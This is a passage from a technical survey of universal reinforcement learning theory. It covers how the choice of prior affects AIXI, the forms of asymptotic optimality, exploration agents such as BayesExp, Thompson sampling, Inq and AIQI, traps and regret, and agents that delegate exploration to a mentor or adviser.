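Müller also gave a more general reason for pessimism. Suppose a computable rule gives each string that machines print the name of another string, with no name used twice. The renamed machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so a method based only on imitation must give a machine and its renamed version the same weight. If the set contains all universal machines, every string has the same probability as infinitely many others, so its probability must be zero. If the set is smaller, its renamed version is an equally good set with different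 weights. He argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face the same ambiguity.

For agents, renaming can include swapping the names of two actions. This turns an environment where α leads to heaven into one where β does, and the way the machines simulate one another gives no reason to prefer either version.

### Symmetric priors

Another approach is to require the prior to give equal weight to environments that differ only by certain renamings. Legg and Veness (2011) did this for the sign of the rewards in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, where they turned Legg-Hutter intelligence into a practical test. They ran randomly generated programs as environments and averaged the rewards an agent collected. Short programs come up more often, so this average already gives more weight to simple environments.

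Legg and Veness wrote that no canonical universal machine exists and that the choice of machine can significantly affect the results. A machine like the programming language Lisp favours environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one like Prolog favours environments with logical rules. A machine that closely resembled the real world would be the most relevant, but far harder to build. They chose BF, a minimal language with eight symbols, and added an instruction for random numbers.

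In their test, rewards range from −100 to +100, and the first bit of each program determines whether the signs of all rewards are reversed. An agent that acts at random gets the same rewards with opposite signs in the two versions, so it scores zero on average, which is 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, worked out the theory for rewards between −1 and 1. They proved that, given a suitable way of encoding histories, one can modify any universal machine so that each environment has the same complexity as the environment with the sign of every reward flipped. On such a machine, every agent that ignores its rewards has an intelligence score of zero. They offered this symmetry as one answer to Leike and Hutter's question of what properties a good machine should have.

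Symmetry pairs each heaven-or-hell environment with its mirror image. If α leads to heaven in one, it leads to hell in the other, so the two cancel and the first action makes almost no difference to the score. Symmetry also prevents an agent that does nothing from getting a high score.

A symmetric prior can still be dogmatic, because the agent's first reward can reveal whether it is in an environment or its mirror image. For example, the environment in which A pays 0.3 and B pays 0.9 has a twin in which A also pays 0.3 but the first pull of B leads to hell, which now means −1 forever. A prior that gives the twin a weight of 45%, the original 5%, and their mirror images the same weights is symmetric. With γ = 0.9, the agent starts with arm A, because A's payment reveals the sign of the rewards. Starting with A has an expected value of about 0.52, against 0.03 for starting with B.

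If A yields 0.3, that rules out both mirror images. The agent now gives the twin a probability of 90%, so pulling B is worth 0.09 − 0.9 = −0.81. It therefore stays with A forever, as it did under the ordinary dogmatic prior.

A designer might demand a different symmetry, in which hell and heaven for pulling B have equal weight, whatever rewards A has given so far. On the old scale from 0 to 1, suppose each has a weight of 45% and the remaining 10% goes to the environment in which B gives 0.9. The expected reward for pulling B is then 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54. The agent leaves A if it gives 0.3 but keeps pulling it forever if it gives 0.6, even if B would give 0.9. Weighting hell and heaven equally thus also leads to particular behaviour, and whether that behaviour is good depends on the true environment.

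Orseau's "good enough" effect occurs under every prior over the class of all computable environments, so even a natural prior would not remove it. At best, such a prior could prevent an agent from refusing to explore at the outset.

### Whether simplicity is objective

Philosophers had raised the same problem about prediction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) considers an observer who has seen a long row of zeros. On an ordinary machine, the simplest continuation is more zeros. But on a machine that Neth calls "gruesome", a row of zeros followed by ones has the shorter program, so the observer expects a change. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. The emeralds seen so far fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and which hypothesis is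 simpler depends on the language used to measure simplicity.

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior usually reply that the choice of machine stops mattering after enough data. All such priors agree on which events are possible, so, by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, their predictions almost surely converge. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes it as standard practice in algorithmic information theory to treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and to prove theorems that hold for every choice.

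Neth objects that nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior, and that its computable approximations do not always converge with one another. Defenders of the prior must therefore either give up the claim that everyone will eventually agree or accept a method that no person or machine can use.

For agents, the reply fails even with unlimited computing power, because the convergence theorem applies only to what happens if both agents follow the same policy. If two agents disagree about whether arm B leads to hell, pulling arm A will not bring them closer to agreement.

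The practice of proving only what holds for every machine also yields little for AIXI beyond on-policy convergence, since its Pareto optimality is trivial.

### The subjectivist answer

A subjectivist, who takes a prior to express somebody's degrees of belief, can accept all of these results and deny that they count against Bayesian agents. A critic who says that the dogmatic agent acts badly has to assume that pulling arm B is probably safe, but the agent believes that it is probably fatal. Given that belief, staying with A is sensible, and pulling B merely because another agent has a different prior would be reckless.

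On this view, the missing invariance theorem is no loss. Whether someone should cross a bridge depends on whether they think it will collapse, so a theory that gave everyone the same advice would have to ignore what they believe. When one agent scores low on another's scale, the two simply disagree about the world, and the second may score equally badly on the first's scale. An agent can't maximise reward under the true probabilities because it doesn't know them, so the most a rational agent can achieve is optimality relative to its own beliefs.

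This answer is hard to fault as an account of what an agent should do once it has a prior. It also lets the theory rule out some behavior. Suppose an agent believes that arm B has a 10% chance of giving a reward of 0.9 per pull, and that if B is bad it would lose only one pull by trying it. If the agent discounts with γ = 0.9 and still stays with an arm that gives 0.3, it is making a mistake by its own standards. In the same spirit, Alexander and Hutter suggest that the dependence on the machine could be an advantage, since different machines could measure different kinds of intelligence. For instance, a machine on which chess-related environments have short programs would measure skill at chess.

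But the universal prior was meant to let a designer who knows nothing about the environment still expect good behaviour, not just to record somebody's beliefs. The weights that result from choosing a reference machine usually don't reflect anyone's considered opinion about arms, traps or hells. If those weights turn out to be dogmatic, showing that the agent acts well according to them gives the designer little reassurance.

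For an agent with a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior, so almost any behaviour can count as rational in this sense. To criticise a policy, one therefore needs either to know the agent's beliefs independently of its behaviour or to have a reason to reject some beliefs as unreasonable. A subjectivist can supply the agent's beliefs, but a designer choosing which prior to build in needs a reason to reject some priors.

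### How later papers describe AIXI

Before the 2015 results, Legg and Veness described AIXI without this qualification, as an agent that converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. Orseau's theorem contradicts this if "can do so" means that some other agent does, because agents that explore more succeed in environments where AIXI fails. Legg and Veness also expected AIXI to score highly on any reference machine if it could train before the test.

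In 2015, Leike and Hutter still allowed that AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, but added that it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also calls AIXI a gold standard, because its environment class is so general. That generality does not settle which prior to use, and it also allows the traps on which dogmatic priors depend. The definition in *A Model-Free Universal AI* at least makes the dependence on the prior visible by referring to the mixture ξ.

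Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat Universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence and describe it in their abstract as "theoretically well understood". Hutter, Legg and Orseau are among the co-authors. The description is fair if it covers the negative theorems, two of which come from Orseau and Hutter. But if the endpoint is the agent with the highest Legg-Hutter score, it depends on the prior, and for some priors that agent never explores.

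## 2011 to 2026: asymptotic optimality as a standard that holds for every prior

An intelligence score averages over environments, using weights that come from a prior. Asymptotic optimality instead judges a policy in each environment separately. It requires the shortfall V*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h) to go to zero as the history h grows, whichever environment μ in the class is the true one. The definition depends on the class and the discount but not on a prior, so designers who use different reference machines will agree on which policies satisfy it. Orseau proved that AIXI does not, but some agents that explore more do.

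### Four kinds of convergence

A shortfall that depends on chance can go to zero in several ways, so the standard has four forms.

| Form | What has to happen in every environment of the class |
|---|---|
| Strong | With probability 1, the shortfall goes to zero |
| In mean | The expected shortfall goes to zero |
| In probability | For every fixed level above zero, the probability that the shortfall exceeds it goes to zero |
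| Weak | With probability 1, the average shortfall over all steps so far goes to zero |

The strong form implies the other three. The in-mean and in-probability forms are equivalent because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1.

Neither weak asymptotic optimality nor asymptotic optimality in mean implies the other. Suppose a policy has a shortfall of 0.5 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and no shortfall at other steps. After 1,000 steps it has made ten mistakes, so its average shortfall is 0.005 and still falling. The policy is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean, because it is always certain to make another mistake.

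Suppose that at each of those steps the policy decides at random whether to waste the whole stretch until the next step, with probability 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. Its expected shortfall goes to zero. But these probabilities add up to infinity, so with probability 1 it wastes infinitely many stretches. Each stretch is as long as everything before it, so the average shortfall keeps returning to about a quarter.

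### Why exploration can never stop

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined strong and weak asymptotic optimality and studied both in the class of all deterministic computable environments. They proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if the discount weights are computable, as all the usual ones are.

In their proof, the agent has two actions, up and down. In environment μ, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent about to press down three times in a row falls short of the optimal value by more than 0.13. A strongly optimal policy must therefore stop making such runs after some step T. Environment ν is the same as μ before T, but from then on the third down in a row and every later down give a reward of 1. The policy acts the same way in ν as in μ, so it never gets this reward and earns at most 1/2 per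 step. Pressing down throughout would be worth 0.9², or 0.81.

Orseau's argument relied on the agent's forecasts and so covered only Bayes-optimal agents. This one doesn't mention beliefs at all.

The same example shows how long an experiment has to last. If the reward of 1 starts with the nth down in a row, pressing down is worth 0.9^(n−1). This is more than a steady 1/2 from pressing up when n is at most 7, and more than a steady 0.01 when n is at most 44. These limits are the effective horizons for ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always stops earlier gets the same rewards whether or not a full run would lead to the reward of 1. Since that reward may become available at any time, an agent that completes the full run and finds nothing has to keep repeating it indefinitely. Leike draws the same conclusion from a similar family of environments.

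The weak form allows this, and Lattimore and Hutter found a policy that meets it under geometric discounting. The policy acts optimally for the first environment on a list of all the environments that fits its history. At step t it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log t steps. Bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million steps, and their effect on the average vanishes over time. But they never stop, and they eventually become longer than any fixed horizon. If the policy kept doing badly, infinitely many bursts would begin when a better course of action was available. One of them would eventually follow that course by chance and refute the environment the agent was relying on. Only finitely many environments come before the true one on the list, so the agent can't keep making this mistake forever.

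No computable deterministic policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal, because a computable environment can run the policy's program and reward only the actions it doesn't take. With the discount weights 1/(t(t+1)), no deterministic policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal, whether or not it is computable. Half of the weight that remains at step t then lies beyond step 2t, so the agent would have to run experiments as long as its entire history so far. A growing horizon helped the Bayesian agent in the bandit problem because a single pull settled the question, but here it makes the necessary experiments longer.

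### BayesExp: exploring when there is enough to learn

Lattimore and Hutter expected that AIXI would become weakly asymptotically optimal with an extra component for exploration. In 2013, Lattimore proved that BayesExp, an agent of this kind, is weakly asymptotically optimal.

BayesExp measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its posterior. A policy's information gain is the drop in entropy the agent expects from following it. At each step, the agent computes the largest information gain any policy offers within the effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold δₜ, which shrinks towards zero over time, the agent follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action.

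The method works because the agent can't expect, under its prior, to gain more information in total than the prior's entropy. Suppose the entropy is 20 bits and the threshold has fallen to 0.01 bits by step one million. The agent can then expect at most 2,000 exploration phases by that step. With γ = 0.9, each lasts at most 44 steps, so together they take up less than 9% of the first million steps. This share goes to zero if the threshold shrinks slowly enough and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. When the agent isn't exploring, no policy could teach it much about the steps that matter. Its forecasts are therefore nearly right even for actions it avoids, and it can rely on them when choosing what to do.

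### Thompson sampling: acting on a random hypothesis

In Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933, the agent samples an environment from its posterior and acts as if that environment were the true one. In the version Leike studies, the agent follows the optimal policy for the sampled environment for a full effective horizon and then samples again. He proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment, with no condition on how the horizon grows.

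He explains the result by sorting the environments that the agent might draw into three groups. In the first, the optimal policy also does well in the true environment, so drawing one of these does no harm. Environments in the second group promise more than the true one can give, so the agent is disappointed when it acts on them and lowers their weight. The third group promises too little. Acting on one of these may teach the agent nothing, since its low forecast may be correct for the policy it recommends. But the true environment belongs to the first group and never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing from that group too. When it does, it earns more than the third group predicted, and those environments lose weight. (His proof for environments that involve chance takes a different route, because bad luck can look like a bad environment.)

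Thompson sampling doesn't meet the strong form, because the agent commits to a course of action. In Leike's counterexample, it must take the same unrewarding action twice to find out whether a better reward has become available. It occasionally samples an environment in which one has, and after taking the action once, it is certain to take it again, although going back would be better. With γ = 0.9, its shortfall at that moment is at least 0.045, and such moments keep occurring, though less and less often.

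### Randomising to reach the strong form

Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible. In his thesis a year later, Leike pointed out that the 2011 proof covers only deterministic policies.

In the choice between up and down, an agent could press down at step t with probability t^(−1/3), independently of its earlier choices. Its shortfall in μ is then at most half that probability, which is 0.05 at step 1,000 and 0.005 at step one million. This holds even when the agent has just pressed down twice, because it will probably press up next. Yet a run of three downs begins at step t with a probability of about 1/t, and these probabilities add up to infinity. The agent can expect about 13 such runs by step one million and another 14 by step one trillion, so in ν it eventually unlocks the reward. A deterministic policy can't keep making such runs while its shortfall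 in μ shrinks to zero, because at the start of each run it is already certain to finish it.

This schedule is too sparse for longer runs. The probability of starting a run of four at step t is about t^(−4/3), which has a finite sum over all t, so the agent makes only finitely many such runs. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) solved the problem for runs of every length in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including those that involve chance.

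Inq considers expeditions, which are plans for the next m steps that promise the largest information gain. At each step it considers expeditions of every length m, including those it could have begun up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the next action of each one with probability

min(1/(m²(m + 1)), η · I),

where I is the information gain that the expedition promised at its start and η is a constant. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. Over all lengths and starting points, the first terms add up to exactly 1, so the total never exceeds 1. To complete a ten-step expedition, Inq has to choose it at ten separate steps, so it is never committed to finishing.

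As with BayesExp, a prior with finite entropy leaves only a limited amount to learn, so the probabilities of exploring fall to zero. Because these probabilities are tied to the information gain, they can reach zero only if the agent has little left to learn from expeditions of any fixed length. By then it can forecast the result of any course of action over its horizon, and it almost always takes the best one.

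The proof needs a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal. Inq is not computable for this class, and they note that no computable policy, even a randomised one, could be strongly asymptotically optimal in it. They also describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike's thesis leaves that question open.

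The experiments compared approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in the same kind of simulated maze that Aslanides and colleagues had used. On a 10 by 10 grid, Inq did about as well as the other two. On a 20 by 20 grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling. The Thompson agent often sampled a maze whose dispenser lay beyond its six-step planning limit, and then moved at random instead of heading for new tiles. The results therefore reflect the short planning limit as much as the exploration rules.

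### How long a bad prior delays the first test

The guarantees for these agents hold for every prior that gives the true environment positive weight and, if the method requires it, has finite entropy. Making such a prior dogmatic adds at most one bit of entropy, so a designer who chose a dogmatic prior by accident would still get an agent that eventually acts well. But the agent uses its prior at every step, and how long it takes to act well depends on that prior.

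Suppose again that arm A gives 0.3 and arm B gives 0.9, and that a dogmatic prior puts all but ε = 0.001 of its weight on the twin in which the first pull of B leads to hell. Each draw by a Thompson sampler then has a one in 1,000 chance of picking the harmless environment, and pulling A never changes that chance. The agent therefore needs 1,000 draws on average before it tests B, and there is a 5% chance that it still hasn't tested B after 3,000. In the full class of computable environments the average is at least as high, because following the dogma is also optimal in some harmless environments. If the agent draws again every 44 steps, it waits for about 44,000 steps and loses 0.6 at each of them.

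The same change of prior costs a sequence predictor at most ten more errors, whereas the Thompson sampler's wait is proportional to 1/ε.

Agents that look for information have a different reason to test B. With ε = 0.001, they are almost certain of the outcome, but the test would still give them 0.0114 bits of information on average. In the table, BayesExp uses the threshold 1/√t, Inq uses η = 1, and both measure information in bits.

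| Prior weight on the harmless environment | Thompson sampling: average steps before it pulls B | BayesExp: step at which it starts exploring | Inq: average steps to its first pull of B, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 396 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 44,000 | 7,685 | 88 |
| 0.000001 | 44 million | 2.2 billion | 47,000 |

The exact numbers depend on the settings, but in every column the wait grows without limit as ε shrinks. The prior also appears in the proof for Inq. For each expedition length, Cohen and colleagues bound total exploration by a quantity proportional to 1/w(μ), and a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.001 can make that bound about 1,000 times larger.

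### An agent without a model of the environment

All of these agents reason about which environment they are in. *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces AIQI, an agent that doesn't. For each available action, AIQI predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy. It picks the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small fixed probability τ it acts at random instead. It learns by comparing its earlier predictions with the rewards that followed.

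The paper proves that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that with probability 1 its shortfall eventually stays below any given level above ε. The shortfall need not go to zero, because AIQI never stops taking random actions. A designer can make ε as small as they like but has to fix it in advance. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the proof requires τ to be at most 0.001 and H to be 66 steps. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem shows that neither AIXI nor any other deterministic policy meets even this looser standard when ε is below 1/4.

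The main proof assumes geometric discounting, and an extension covers discount weights that fall faster. The proof also assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the hypotheses AIQI considers must include the true probabilities of its own future rewards. This is hard to arrange because those rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictions. The paper shows that one can meet the condition with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may consult it.

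Hutter's self-optimising theorem does not carry over to AIQI. If another policy produced the history, AIQI may learn the values of actions under that policy and then choose poor actions itself.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reports that simple exploration strategies, such as taking random actions, are asymptotically optimal only in much more restricted classes. Random actions are enough for AIQI because it takes them at a fixed rate τ and the standard is looser. With two actions, AIQI always has a chance of at least (τ/2)^m of following any given sequence of m actions. So if its predictions become nearly right for what it actually does, they must also become nearly right for every such sequence. If τ went to zero, so would this minimum, and the predictions could have a small overall error while being badly wrong about a rare sequence.

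With τ = 0.001, AIQI would pull arm B by chance about once in 2,000 steps, whatever its prior. Longer experiments would happen far less often. Unless its predictions already favour pressing down, AIQI would press down three times in a row about once in 8 billion steps.

### The objection from finite time

Asymptotic optimality is a condition on the limit, so it doesn't constrain what an agent does in any finite number of steps. For example, a policy could copy the first 44 actions of AIXI's counterpart that minimises expected reward, then switch to Inq. With γ = 0.9, this policy's Legg-Hutter intelligence is within 0.01 of the lowest possible score, yet the policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. It would still be strongly asymptotically optimal if it switched after a billion steps.

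The dogmatic Thompson sampler is a less contrived example. With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.9 and a new draw every 44 steps, its value at the first step is 0.3006, compared with 0.3 for a dogmatic AIXI and 0.9 for the best policy. By the time the agent is likely to learn anything, discounting has reduced the later rewards to almost nothing.

Exploration can also be a bad choice under a reasonable prior. In an example from Leike, with numbers added here, one arm is known to give a reward of 0.95. Of 100 other arms, one gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A Thompson sampler that draws again after every pull tries about 50 worthless arms before it finds the best one. An agent that stays with the known arm gets only 0.05 less per step than the best arm gives, so the sampler needs about 990 steps to catch up in total reward.

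Lattimore and Hutter largely accept the objection. They write that "in practise we usually care about more immediate behaviour", and expect a definition that captures this to be hard to find. Cohen and colleagues likewise say that strong asymptotic optimality does not guarantee efficacy, but they defend it as a requirement that the agent learn to make the best of whatever situation it is in.

Leike defends asymptotic optimality by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Of the standards he considers, it is the only one that is attainable in general environments, independent of the prior and able to exclude some policies. A stronger standard would limit how long an agent may take to come within ε of the best value with high probability, but he considers useful limits of this kind impossible in such a large class of environments.

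This explains why the standard has no deadline. A designer who needs one has to assume more about the world. For classes of bandits or ergodic Markov decision processes, researchers can prove limits on the total reward an agent loses while it learns. In the two-arm problem, a designer who knew that the harmless environment had a prior weight of at least 1% could guarantee that a Thompson sampler would test arm B within 100 draws on average, but that guarantee again depends on the prior.

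## 2016 to 2026: the danger of exploring everything, and weaker standards that allow for it

Asymptotic optimality is measured from an agent's present position onwards, so it leaves out any permanent damage the agent has already done. Regret, the usual standard for bandits, includes that damage because it is always counted from step 1. The regret of π in μ over m steps is the highest expected total undiscounted reward that any policy could earn in those steps, minus the expected total undiscounted reward of π. A policy has sublinear regret if its regret divided by m goes to zero as m grows, which means that its average reward per step approaches the best possible average.

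### A choice that no policy gets right in both worlds

Leike uses the two earlier environments, in which the first action decides everything, to show that regret can be impossible to control. In one, α leads to heaven and β to hell, and in the other the effects are swapped.

| First action | Regret over m steps if α leads to heaven | Regret over m steps if β leads to heaven |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | m |
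| β | m | 0 |
| α with probability q, otherwise β | (1 − q)m | qm |

The two regrets in each row add up to m, so the regret is at least m/2 in one of the environments, and the prior only determines which one. Over a million steps that is at least 500,000, whereas a good policy for a two-armed bandit has a worst-case regret on the order of √(2m), or about 1,400. Both environments are computable, so no policy has sublinear regret in every computable environment. More careful exploration doesn't help, because the agent must take its first action before it can observe anything, and that action can't be undone.

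### Two faults of asymptotic optimality

In this pair of environments, every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, because an agent already in heaven or hell has no shortfall. A policy that goes straight to hell meets the standard even though its regret is m, the largest possible.

The standard also pushes agents towards traps. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.3 and arm B leads to hell. The class of all computable environments includes some where B leads to heaven, perhaps only from some late step onwards, and the agent can't rule these out without pulling B. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in those environments too, so it eventually pulls B. Leike, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord for the formulation, writes, "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

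### Trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who had designed Inq, proved a general theorem about this dilemma in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider the class of all environments with computable probabilities and assume "No Heaven", meaning that in the true environment the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. Without this assumption, an agent that already received nearly the maximum reward could stop experimenting because it would have nothing to gain.

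The theorem applies to any event, including the agent's destruction, which gives the paper its title. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable plan for k steps would cause the event with probability greater than some ε. For a delivery robot, the situation might be standing at the top of a staircase, and the plan might be to drive forward for three steps. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, covering only situations that recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

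Most of the proof shows that the agent carries out every such plan infinitely often. The argument starts with a one-step plan. Suppose the agent carries it out n − 1 times and then never again. Let ν be an environment that matches the true one until the agent has carried out the plan n times, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable and fits everything the agent ever sees. Each time the situation recurs, one action would take the agent to heaven in ν, but the agent doesn't take it. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays clearly below 1, so it repeatedly falls short of the optimal value in ν by an amount that doesn't shrink, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.

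The argument extends to longer plans one step at a time. If the agent carries out the first 49 steps of a 50-step plan infinitely often, each time it finishes the 49th step it could again be one action away from heaven, so it must keep taking the 50th step. This result is stronger than the earlier finding that an agent has to explore over its whole effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, a heaven 50 steps away is worth only about 0.005, but the agent still eventually completes the plan.

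If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and at most about 0.004% after 1,000. Its chance of surviving infinitely many attempts is zero, so the agent is eventually destroyed unless the opportunity stops recurring.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction, because for a capable agent in the real world this would mean a huge loss of abilities. That is an interpretation, and the theorem also allows a better outcome in which someone blocks the agent's access to the danger. But the agent's safety would then depend on that intervention rather than on how it explores.

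The theorem also doesn't specify when the harm will occur. The dogmatic Thompson sampler that took about 44,000 steps on average to try arm B would take just as long if B really led to hell. The delay was a weakness when B was harmless, but in this case it would protect the agent for a while.

According to the paper, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this way even without the No Heaven assumption. AIQI does too, because it never stops taking random actions. AIXI may stop exploring, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this reasonable given their result. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

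### Leaving the experiments to a mentor

The paper introduces an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, who might be human. Mentee has one prior over environments and another over the policies the mentor might follow. Both must have finite entropy and give positive weight to the truth. The more information Mentee expects to gain from watching the mentor act for the next few steps, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

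If the effective horizon is bounded, as under geometric discounting, then with probability 1 the chance that Mentee hands control to the mentor goes to zero, and in the long run Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. As in the proof for Inq, the agent eventually has almost nothing left to learn by exploring, so its forecasts become nearly right for both its own policy and the mentor's. Since it picks the policy with the highest forecast, it can't keep doing worse than the mentor, and unlike an agent that only imitates, it can do better.

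The guarantee depends little on the prior and holds even if the prior is dogmatic. The guaranteed reward depends on the mentor. If the mentor always pulls arm A, a dogmatic Mentee may also pull arm A forever.

Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but its other actions may not be. Suppose it gives equal probability to B paying 0.9 and to B leading to hell, while the mentor knows that B leads to hell and always pulls A. Mentee expects 0.45 from B and 0.3 from A, so it pulls B the first time it acts for itself. The mentor's avoidance of B gives no warning, because Mentee's prior treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent. The guarantee still holds afterwards, since the mentor couldn't earn anything in hell either. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that poor generalisation could destroy Mentee when it isn't exploring. (Pessimistic agents, which judge a plan by how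 badly it might plausibly turn out, address this problem.)

They tested Mentee in a 10 by 10 maze with traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, and it handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's advantage comes largely from the mentor's knowledge, which the other agents could not use.

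### Recoverable environments

Sublinear regret becomes possible again if the environment forgives mistakes. Suppose the worst possible policy acts for t − 1 steps and the optimal policy then takes over. Leike calls μ recoverable if the damage at the moment of the change goes to zero as t grows. Formally, let h be the history of the first t − 1 steps, and let π* be the optimal policy in μ. The condition is that

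max over π of |E[V*(μ | h) when π* acts] − E[V*(μ | h) when π acts]| → 0.

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) The heaven-or-hell environments fail this test, because the difference is always 1.

Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on the discount. Suppose the agent normally gets a reward of 1 at every step, but after a wrong turn it must walk back for ten steps without reward. With γ = 0.9, the walk reduces the agent's value by 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, no matter how old the agent is. The environment is therefore not recoverable for this agent, although no mistake in it is permanent. With the weights γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon keeps growing, and the same walk reduces the agent's value by about 5% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step one million.

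Leike proves that if μ is recoverable and π is asymptotically optimal in mean in μ, then π has sublinear regret, provided that the discount satisfies three conditions. All weights must be positive, because a policy could waste any step that has no weight. The weights must never increase, or the policy might make the mistakes that lose the most reward at steps with unusually low weight. The horizon must also grow more slowly than the agent's age. With the weights 1/t², for example, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so the agent could repeatedly explore for a fixed fraction of its life so far.

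The proof shows where these conditions enter. Suppose that from step t₀ onwards, the discounted average of the reward π loses to any rival stays below ε. Then its total loss over m steps is at most

t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the effective horizon at step m. The first term allows for losing everything before t₀, and the last covers the steps near m, where the policy may be giving up reward for the sake of gains that come too late to count. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, the loss over a million steps is at most about 29,000, or 2.9% of the largest possible total. Over 100 million steps it is at most 1.1%. Since ε can be as small as one likes for a late enough t₀, the percentage eventually goes to zero.

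Geometric discounting meets the three conditions, but its fixed horizon makes recoverability very hard to satisfy, as the ten-step walk shows. If the horizon grows, every weakly communicating finite-state process is recoverable. A process is weakly communicating, roughly, if the agent can always get back from any state to the others that matter. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean under any discount, so it has sublinear regret in all recoverable environments of its class if the discount meets the three conditions. The proof that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal needs a bounded horizon, so Leike's theorem applies to Inq only in the few environments that are recoverable with such a horizon.

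This result only requires the prior to give the true environment positive weight. It depends mostly on the environment, where mistakes must be recoverable. A Thompson sampler doesn't check whether they are, so it explores in the same way in an environment full of traps.

Without recoverability, regret can be linear even for an agent that knows μ. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or 0.4 at every step. With γ = 0.5, the first option has discounted value 0.5 and the second 0.4, so the optimal policy takes the 1. Its regret over m steps is 0.4m − 1, because regret weights all rewards equally, including later ones that the agent discounts almost to nothing.

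### An adviser who avoids traps

Many results in reinforcement learning avoid the problem by dividing time into episodes. Either the agent returns to the start after each episode, or the standard judges each episode from the state the earlier ones left the agent in. An agent can then fall into a trap in the first episode and still count as successful. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proved a regret bound that needs no resets and counts the full loss from every trap. The agent may let an adviser choose an action, and it then sees the action and its result.

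The environments are Markov decision processes with finitely many states, and the agent considers N hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes the environment and how the adviser acts in it. In every hypothesis the adviser is what Kosoy calls ε-sane, which means it never takes an action that destroys value in the long run, and in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

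The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, but before each action it checks whether every hypothesis still under consideration gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it; otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, since even a very improbable one could otherwise force it to keep delegating.

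In the heaven-or-hell problem, neither first action passes the check, because under one hypothesis the adviser would never take α and under the other it would never take β. So the agent delegates, the adviser takes the action that leads to heaven, and the regret is zero.

The adviser's behaviour is also evidence about the dangers it avoids, but Mentee could not use this evidence. Suppose the agent is unsure whether arm B gives a reward of 0.9 or leads to hell. If B is good, a sane adviser pulls it with a probability above ε in each delegation, and one pull shows that B is harmless. If ε is 5% and the adviser has pulled only A in 90 delegations, the odds that B is good have fallen at least a hundredfold.

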